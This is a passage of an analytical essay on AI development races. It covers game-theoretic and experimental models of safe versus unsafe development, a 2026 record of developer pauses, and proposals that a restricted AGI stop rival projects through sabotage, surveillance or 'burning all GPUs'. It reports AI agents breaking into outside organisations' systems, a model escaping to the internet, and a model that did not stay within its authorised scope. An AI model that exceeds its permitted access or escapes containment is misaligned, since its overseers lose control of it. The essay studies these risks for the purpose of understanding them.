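Now suppose a rival with moderate doubts thinks that rushing carries a 20% risk, whoever does it, and that a mutual slowdown would remove the risk entirely. Rushing alone is worth 0.8 to it, a mutual slowdown 0.75 and a mutual race 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the rival won't voluntarily slow down when another developer does, but it would gain from an enforced agreement. It would follow voluntarily only if it put the risk of rushing above 25%.

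A careful developer may achieve more by convincing a sceptical rival of the danger than by pausing. A pause could help convince the rival, since a company that gives up revenue is more believable than one that only issues warnings. But the rival may suspect that the developer paused for another reason, such as a training run that went badly.

### A race in rounds

Carlsmith's countries each choose once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which a developer can react to what its opponent did in the previous round.

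A developer that always works safely needs *W* rounds to finish, and safe work costs *c* per round. Unsafe work has no such cost and is *s* times as fast, so a developer that always uses it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. In each round, the two developers share an income *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, *B*, which the two developers split if they tie.

An unsafe developer takes two risks. In each round, others may discover that it is working unsafely, and it then earns nothing for that round. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The chance of disaster is *p* multiplied by the share of rounds in which it worked unsafely. If *p* is 60% and half its rounds were unsafe, the chance is 30%.

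Each developer in the model follows one of three strategies: always work safely, never work safely, or start safely and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate those with higher earnings rather than calculate the best strategy, and they record which strategies spread.

In a short race, the prize *B* matters far more than the income from each round. Two safe developers take *W* rounds to finish, so each earns an average of *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe developers work *s* times as fast but lose the prize with probability *p*, so each earns an average of (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Working safely is therefore better for both when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast.

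Safe work needs a higher *p* than this to spread, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, safe work earns more only when

*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*),

which means that *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in the example. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off working safely, but unsafe work takes over. With more than two teams the range grows, since it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

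Copying the opponent doesn't help in a short race. The copier works safely in the first round, falls behind an unsafe opponent and never catches up, so its retaliation comes too late to change who wins the prize.

Detection also has little effect, because an unsafe developer that is caught loses one round's income but can still win the prize. In one of the paper's examples, the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 per round. Putting these numbers into the paper's payoffs shows that raising the chance of detection from zero to 50% lowers the threshold for safe work only from 77.5% to 76.8%.

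If the same race takes a million rounds instead, the prize hardly matters and developers' payoffs come almost entirely from their income. A 50% chance of detection is then enough for safe work to beat unsafe work at any risk of disaster. With no detection, developers who always work safely need *p* to be above 64% to do better than unsafe ones, but copiers need only 25%. The 25% figure is too low, because the paper's payoffs leave out the disaster risk from the unsafe rounds that copiers play. Including it would raise their threshold to about 50%, which still makes conditional caution more robust than unconditional caution.

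A careful developer therefore has some influence over its rival in a long race, through its own response and through anything that helps outsiders notice unsafe work, but very little in a short one. Developers may behave as if a long race is short, because their behaviour depends on how close they believe the prize is.

Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, particularly in long races where disasters are unlikely. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff. They consider disasters whose harm is shared among the developers in the race, but they don't count harm to anyone else, so this conclusion doesn't apply to an AI that could kill people who had no part in building it.

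The model also lets any developer meet any other, whereas real companies have unequal influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the developers on networks where a few have many connections and most have few. Unsafe work became much less common in nearly all the conditions they tried, but it barely changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on the few well-connected developers.

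That would be encouraging for a careful developer that others imitate, but the simulated networks have hundreds of members or more, while only a handful of companies compete to build the most advanced AI. Safe work spreads through these networks because it earns more locally, so a real company that loses customers by being careful is unlikely to attract imitators.

### What human players did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a version of this race with people. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The players could see each other's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

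The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, which gives nine rounds on average. If both players were safe, each earned 1 point per round, and if both were unsafe, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. A setback affected only the player who had taken the risk.

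The table gives each player's expected points in a nine-round race if both stick to the same choice throughout. The figures follow from the rules and are not in the paper.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, a player should always choose unsafe development. At 60% and 90%, players who stick to one choice are in a stag hunt, and two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones. Players who can change course can also use other strategies, such as making one unsafe move and then copying the opponent. In the paper's evolutionary model, that strategy does best at 60%, while starting safely and then copying does best at 90%.

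Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was almost exactly zero, although an unsafe winner stood to lose far more at 90%.

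The researchers added the 10% group later, after an updated model suggested a clearer difference there. The difference appeared, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. A figure caption reports less unsafe play at 10%, but the regression estimates and the discussion point to more, which is also what one would expect from the payoffs.

The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people followed their opponents. In a model with no interactions between the predictors, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. For a player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing it, that would mean a chance of about 70%.

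The same pattern means that safe moves tended to follow safe moves, as a careful developer would hope. But it doesn't prove that one player's restraint caused the other's, because a pair may have settled into a cautious or a reckless race for other reasons. Fernández Domingos and Han also report a regression that gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. There, the estimated effect of the opponent's last move falls from 0.64 to 0.28 on the regression's scale and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

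The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. These results therefore give only a little support to the race models' prediction that laggards gamble.

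The most important difference from AGI is that a reckless player could ruin only his own result. His opponent had nothing to fear from his success except losing the prize. If the disaster ruined both players, a careful player might try harder to make his opponent less reckless, or might give up caution because his opponent could ruin everything anyway. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. The players were also members of the public competing for small sums, without shareholders, staff or governments to answer to.

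### The record of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work they could have done, or said they would hold it back. The table lists these decisions, and one policy change in the other direction, alongside what competitors did at about the same time.

| Date | Decision | What rivals did in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic weakens its pledge to pause | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI overtakes it with GPT-5.4 Pro |
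| February to June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, and Meta releases Muse Spark |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run until 28 August | Meta releases Muse Glimmer (10 August), and SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic pauses its higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), and OpenAI starts to release GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
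| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra without its full cyber abilities | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
| Late September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), and Google announces Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Google releases four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
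| November to January | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | OpenAI calls for common safety standards (30 November) |

Competition weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was still prepared to give up a lead by pausing, but not to stop competing.

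According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic, the company's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that it had held back Mythos from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the meantime, so at least one rival did not pause.

The summer pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured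 tests. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its use of some risky training environments and halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities.

Competitors kept releasing models throughout. Meta launched the open-weight model Muse Glimmer (Hindustan Times, 2026), Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 (9to5Mac, 2026), and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber in September (iClarified, 2026). 3.8 Flash Cyber is specifically for cybersecurity, the field in which OpenAI was restricting access to Astra.

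OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted less than two weeks. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

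OpenAI made a larger sacrifice when it shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Google took the opposite course two days after that news and announced Gemini 4 Argon, though with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google (2026) in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical and rather partisan account, counts four Gemini 4 releases by 18 November.

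### What developers and politicians said

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Employees of frontier laboratories also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", supporting a slowdown.

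Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted his support (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

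Altman's promise is the clearest recorded case of one developer matching another. It was also a fairly small concession, since a company can admit evaluators without stopping any training. Amodei hadn't announced a pause that day, so there was none for other developers to match. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety work.

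Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. But he also disclosed that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). This suggests that he sees some risk but thinks each company can manage its own.

Trump was more dismissive, as Axios (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. Later in September he vowed never to "stifle" the industry, although he also signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, also disagreed with the call to slow down. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that Nvidia makes its money from AI infrastructure, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

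In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his description of the delay as very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Amodei, their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

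Anthropic also barred any model that advances the frontier from work on more capable successors for its first 14 days, except for safety research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were doing the same. Smaller experiments continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

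OpenAI responded within hours but did not announce a pause of its own. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required at each threshold. Business Standard reports that they also wanted common standards, so that companies that take time over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

A developer might say this in a stag hunt, where it will hold back once it is sure the others will, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would gain from a rule that bound everyone. The statement doesn't show which game OpenAI thinks it is playing, but it does suggest that the company doesn't regard voluntary restraint as enough. OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether competitors could lawfully agree to slow down, since such an agreement might count as a cartel.

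### What so few cases can show

No developer in this record paused training and cited a rival's pause as the reason. This is weak evidence that rivals don't follow, because they had little opportunity to follow most of these decisions.

Rivals can't reciprocate a pause they don't know about, and some pauses were nearly over before outsiders learned of them. OpenAI announced its August pause on 18 August, two weeks after stopping the training. Anthropic's delay was public before it made headlines. Tech Trenches found it in the company's share prospectus of 26 October, which listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Even so, competitors had only a few weeks to change plans for training runs that take months to prepare.

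The releases in the table are even weaker evidence of how rivals responded. A company that launches a model a week after a competitor pauses will have trained it long before the pause. Releases are also so frequent that some are likely to fall within a pause by chance. If four rivals each released an important model every two months on average, at random times, the chance of at least one release in a given two-week period would be about 60%. Over six weeks it would be about 94%. So we can't tell from a release during a pause whether the rival was exploiting the pause or hadn't noticed it.

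When two developers did slow down at about the same time, they may have had a common reason. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Each had its own accident to deal with, so the overlap isn't evidence that one followed the other. OpenAI's September pause came soon after Amodei's first essay, but it also followed an escape by one of OpenAI's own models.

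Laboratories may also share a financial reason to slow down. Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor quoted in the Chinese article, argues that slowing down suits them because each more capable model costs far more than the last and investors want to see a path to profit. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the November announcement, but the company was also joining a major stock index that day, so the rise can't be attributed to the essay. If a company gives up little by slowing down at that point, its rivals learn little about how much it would sacrifice for safety.

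Outsiders also struggle to verify that a pause took place. The blog Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Invited evaluators see more than the public, but not everything. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards.

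These cases are better evidence of how much ground a developer loses by pausing than of whether rivals pause too. Two weeks is short compared with the roughly four months between the best open and closed models, so the short pauses can't have changed the order of the race by much. By Amodei's own account, holding back Mythos for four months may have changed it considerably. None of these cases shows what rivals would do if a leader stopped for a year.

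In a more informative test, a developer would announce a pause months ahead, for reasons its competitors did not share, with dates outsiders could check. Researchers would then compare when rivals started their next large training runs with the schedules they had set before the announcement.

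## Could a restricted AGI stop riskier projects?

A careful developer that can't rely on its rivals to slow down might try to stop them, most obviously by using its own AGI. People proposed using a limited AI this way long before the current race.

### From the AI Nanny to the task AGI

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to delay the "Singularity", the point at which machines far cleverer than people start to remake the world. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) argues that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage with it, and that human regulators are too slow to keep up. If the United States gave up AI, Goertzel expected China and Russia to treat this as an opportunity rather than do the same. He therefore suggested building an AI guardian to keep the planet under control while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted.

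Goertzel's AI Nanny would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would strongly discourage it from changing those goals, quickly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would prevent technologies that threatened its work and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

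The Nanny is limited in how fast it can grow but has enormous power over everything else. Goertzel puts it as far above humans as humans are above apes, and Turchin and colleagues object that such a system would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals stay good for people. Goertzel replies that the hardest of these is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself, which the Nanny wouldn't do. That is a fair answer to part of the objection, but somebody still has to get the goals right. Two of the goals Goertzel proposes could easily conflict, since a popular new AI product might threaten the Nanny's work while a strong majority opposed banning it.

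Turchin and colleagues describe weaker versions of the Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. A smarter one would add a large neural network that relies more on stored knowledge than on fresh reasoning, or a police force of narrow AIs. None of these designs includes a way for the Nanny to gain power. In Goertzel's view, either one party installs it without asking anyone else, or the strongest governments cooperate more closely than they do today.

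Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, looks at the problem more generally. A fast takeoff is a sudden jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If every AI project carries some risk of a catastrophic takeoff, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. For example, with ten projects a year and a 1% risk from each, the chance of surviving seven years is about 49%. If an AI stopped nine in ten projects, the chance of survival would take about 70 years to fall that far, which is a very useful delay but doesn't end the danger.

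Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination among governments;
- a sovereign AI, meaning a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale;
- an AI-empowered project, in which people use a powerful AI's abilities to end the danger;
- a decisive advantage from some other technology.

Any plan to stop riskier projects has to cope with governments that may regulate or take over AI projects, and with developers that can't or won't pay for proper control. Turchin and colleagues add that Dewey distinguishes a proactive AI, which prevents other AIs from being built, from a reactive one, which only limits the harm from their takeoffs. Dewey thinks an AI that doesn't improve itself could do either.

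A restricted AGI fits the third strategy, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out what kind of system it might be. The page *Limited AGI* on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment ideas, describes a task AGI as an advanced AI that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. Such goals may need only limited resources and mental abilities. For instance, a developer who wants a better battery could build an AI that never models human minds in detail, which is safer than letting it model them and trusting it not to misuse what it learns.

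A restricted AGI would matter to the rest of the world if it could perform a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* says researchers use the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard" by securing a win or making one far more likely. The page keeps the definition strict because people tend to broaden such terms.

In the version most relevant here, the AI's operators ask it for a way to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible to everything else. The AI provides a method and waits for its next task. The operators decide when to use the method, and existing governments continue to govern. If the operators can block every rival project indefinitely, they have something close to a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top), though only in AI. A ten-year block would be a pause.

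### The window

A restricted AGI can stop riskier projects only if it is strong enough to stop every rival, weak enough to stay safely restricted, and ready before any rival's system is dangerous. Let *S* be the capability needed to stop the rivals, *H* the highest capability at which the developer can still keep its system safely restricted, and *D* the capability at which a careless developer's system becomes dangerous.

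The plan is possible only if *S* is no higher than *H*. It also has to work in time. Suppose the most advanced rival follows the same path *L* months behind, and the careful developer needs *T* months to get from *D* to *S*. The developer then has

*L* − *T* months

in which to act. With a six-month lead and a four-month climb, it has two months to decide on the act and complete it. If its restrictions slow the climb by half, *T* rises to six months and the window disappears. The developer gets more time than its lead only if *S* is below *D*, so that a system can stop the others before any of them is dangerous.

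The measured leads are short, so these numbers matter and much depends on where *S* lies. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and the leading American laboratories were even closer to each other.

Stopping every rival is a demanding standard. If an act has a 95% chance of stopping each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 77% chance of stopping all five. On the same assumptions, the chance of stopping all 72 AGI programmes counted in the 2020 survey mentioned earlier is about 2%. Most of those programmes were far from building an AGI, and a single method such as disabling chips might stop them all at once. But programmes that are harmless today can become dangerous as methods improve, so the act must keep working against later rivals.

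Arbital gives two reasons why it is hard to keep an AGI safely restricted. More resources and skill help with almost any task, so the developer has to work throughout the system to suppress the tendency to seek them. An AGI also doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so the developer can't simply set its ability in each area to a different level.

Stopping other laboratories poses another difficulty, because they use much the same chips, software and security as the careful developer. An AI that could defeat their defences could probably defeat its owner's too, so the skill needed to reach *S* may lower *H*.

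### Yudkowsky's case against weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky did much to spread the idea of a pivotal act, but he argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no weak AI could perform one. The essay is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

He first argues that time is limited. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous AGI. He expects that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to as well. If the leading actors all hold back, they only postpone this, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide. Building a harmless system doesn't remove the time limit. He points out that a sponge is harmless too, and building one wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months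 later.

His standard example of a strong enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend it, and he calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. He chose it because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unthinkable, and he can at least truthfully say he isn't proposing this one.

Yudkowsky argues that if people could stop riskier projects themselves, they could do it now and wouldn't need to wait for AI. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. He concludes that the AI must do something its operators could not have worked out, so its safety can't depend on its being weak. He compares such a system to a nuclear core that will melt down unless its designers' precautions keep working.

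It would also be hard to train a restricted AGI to stop other projects. A developer can teach an AI an ordinary skill by letting it fail millions of times where failure does little harm, but nobody can practise shutting down the world's AI projects, because people would notice the first failed attempt. The system would have to apply what it learned from safe tasks to a very different and dangerous one, and its restraint would have to carry over too. Yudkowsky doubts that a developer can leave out the unwanted abilities, since an AI that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

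A *restricted* AGI might still be able to perform a pivotal act, but Yudkowsky argues that a system too weak to be dangerous could not. He would settle for a strong system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to manage even that. In terms of the window, he believes *S* is far above the level at which a system is too weak to be dangerous, so *H* depends entirely on how well developers can align a powerful system.

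The dilemma seems to me to leave out jobs that are within human ability but need more people than anyone could hire. A trained inspector can check the records of one data centre, for example, but no government has enough inspectors to check every data centre around the clock. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than the inspector could do it. So an act can need AI without needing superhuman intelligence. This doesn't deal with the opponents, who can still refuse to hand over their records.

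Yudkowsky's claim is also hard to prove, because it covers every possible act. He reports that people have looked for a weak act and not found one, which is reasonable evidence about the kinds of acts they considered. One commenter in a related online discussion pointed out that MIRI might have a workable plan too dangerous to publish, but thought outsiders had to allow that its members might be deluding themselves.

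### Persuasion, monitoring and narrow strength

Several proposals try to lower *S* by replacing physical destruction with gentler methods. The researcher John Wentworth mentions AI-written propaganda, which wouldn't necessarily turn governments against the developer, though he offers it only to show how varied the options are. Turchin and colleagues imagine an AI with a genius for negotiation that everyone would want to hire and that might unite the world without a war.

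Yudkowsky scorns the weaker forms of this, such as releasing a language model on Twitter to improve public debate. A stronger form might work but would be very hard to restrict, because an AI that can change the minds of whole governments can also change the minds of the few people who guard its limits. The laboratory assistant Mateusz described was fairly safe partly because it understood human psychology poorly, a safeguard that a master negotiator can't have.

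Monitoring needs the least intelligence. Turchin and colleagues think a collection of narrow services like those Drexler describes, with no agent in charge, could provide enough surveillance to catch a rogue AI. But surveillance only finds the project, and someone with a police force or an army still has to shut it down. The sensors also have to be where the rival's computers are. They suggest uniting most of the world peacefully and bringing in the remaining "rogue states" by force, so governments would have to do much of the work.

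An AI could also be overwhelmingly strong in one field. Turchin and colleagues cite Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage just by being good at designing weapons or planning strategy, without improving itself. Their example is a narrow AI that calculates nuclear war scenarios so well that its owner could strike with little fear of retaliation. Such a program might be easy to box and have no goals of its own, so it could satisfy *S* ≤ *H*. But it would make a nuclear first strike possible, and they count nuclear attack among the morally unacceptable ways to stop AI.

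A comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests a less destructive option, in which an AGI helps to build computer emulations of human brains. Its owners could then run thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who might solve the remaining problems before a rival caught up. This is attractive because it produces human minds rather than a weapon, but it is hardly a weak act, since nobody knows how to emulate a human brain.

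### Cyber sabotage and the evidence from 2026

If AI improves gradually, the careful developer won't have tiny robots that can hunt down chips. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), expects an AGI in that situation to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their software instead, and then to monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. He warns that the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

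Cyber evaluations in 2026 are more directly relevant to this proposal than to any other. The AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks show that leading systems are becoming strong at cyber tasks. Most of the time, those systems remain under their developers' control. This somewhat supports the idea that an AI could be strong enough in one relevant skill before it is dangerous in every other way.

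The same evidence also suggests that the window may be narrow or may not exist. Breaking into a simulated company is much easier than keeping a well-funded laboratory shut, because a laboratory with backups can repair its systems and start again. Open-weight models are also only months behind the frontier in hacking ability, so a rival would soon have similar tools for attack and defence.

The last reason is the most worrying, because the agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026, and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, got around their restrictions while far less capable than an AI would need to be to stop every rival. So with current methods, *H* looks lower than *S*. Better containment could raise *H*, since some of the break-ins happened in badly configured tests. But no public evaluation has measured whether an AI could permanently disable a rival's project, or whether it would stop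 once it had.

In his essay, Herd worries about a world in which many people have AGIs and whoever attacks first wins. A reader objected that a winning first attack is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be all that difficult in such a world. If they were too difficult, the reader argued, the attacker couldn't stop new AIs from displacing its own. Herd answered that an act can be feasible and still be bloody, in which case decent people would put it off and the worst actor might go first.

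Any method that would let a restricted AGI stop its rivals is also open to those rivals, whose systems have fewer restrictions to slow them down. A careful developer therefore benefits from an easy pivotal act only if it can carry one out before its rivals can, and is willing to.

### Why the intention may make the race worse

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a developer may do harm by planning a pivotal act, even if it never carries one out. He was responding to people who told him, often in earnest, that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. He uses "force" to mean sabotage of computers or hardware, media campaigns designed to close competitors, and threats.

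Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some later project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets it. He denies that the first laboratory must therefore stop the others by itself. He argues that before the laboratory has an AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation.

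A laboratory that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they will find it hard to work with other institutions or trust new colleagues. Once the laboratory has a powerful tool, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Competitors will hear about the plan from people who change jobs. They will then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder to act first.

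States may react in the same way. Turchin and colleagues note that if an American AI prevented the creation of a Chinese one, international law might treat this as an act of war, and that a country facing such a threat might launch a nuclear strike before the AI was finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance.

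*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* illustrates the racing effect with a small game in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to pursue AI aggressively. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both and the status quo is worth 0. The post's author had a computer do the algebra and did not check the results carefully, but an example is easy to work through by hand.

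Suppose each of two developers values building the first friendly AI at 1 and seeing the other build it at 0, and each aggressive project has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the first friendly AI can stop all other development (a "pivotal act"), the world faces the 60% risk only once, even when both developers race. Without a pivotal act, both projects run to completion and both must turn out safe, so the risk of catastrophe is 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

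| What the developers do | Your payoff if the winner can stop the other | Your payoff if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| Only you race | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Both race | −0.40 | −0.76 |
| Only the other races | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Without a pivotal act, each developer does better by holding back no matter what the other does, so neither races. Carlsmith described this hopeful case, in which a second rushed system adds to the danger. If a pivotal act is available, a developer that expects the other to race does better by racing too. Each will then hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same, as in a stag hunt.

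The example also contains the best argument *for* pivotal acts. If both developers will race anyway, the act cuts the risk from 84% to 60%. On these numbers, a credible plan for a pivotal act increases the overall danger only if it makes a race more than 1.4 times as likely. People should therefore want the plan if they think the race is already certain, but not if they think developers might still hold back.

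### A process shared among many institutions

Critch doesn't object to changing humanity's course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many institutions do this in stages. His example is an "AI immune system" consisting of a much more secure internet and devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal process if companies designed the devices and individual states chose to install them, but a pivotal act if one laboratory forced the system on the world.

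He is also willing for humanity to have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI laboratories to build them. The careful developer's restricted AGI could still find security flaws, design detectors and supply evidence of danger, while public institutions, rather than the developer, kept the power to shut things down.

In a similar 2026 proposal, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project call for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they would slow research, require more transparency from laboratories, and spread power across more companies and countries. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan as the least bad one Kokotajlo knows of, and says it aims partly to avoid concentrating unprecedented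 power in a few hands. He recommends the plan but doesn't predict that anyone will adopt it.

Defenders of the pivotal act doubt that such a process would ever finish. Wentworth points to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Despite frightening demonstrations and many ideas for regulation, the world hasn't banned the work. He considers this an easier case than AI, because everyone understands plagues and no huge industry depends on the research. He accepts that planning to act alone causes problems, but he thinks a developer that does so is orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than one that waits for the major governments to agree, and that this outweighs everything else.

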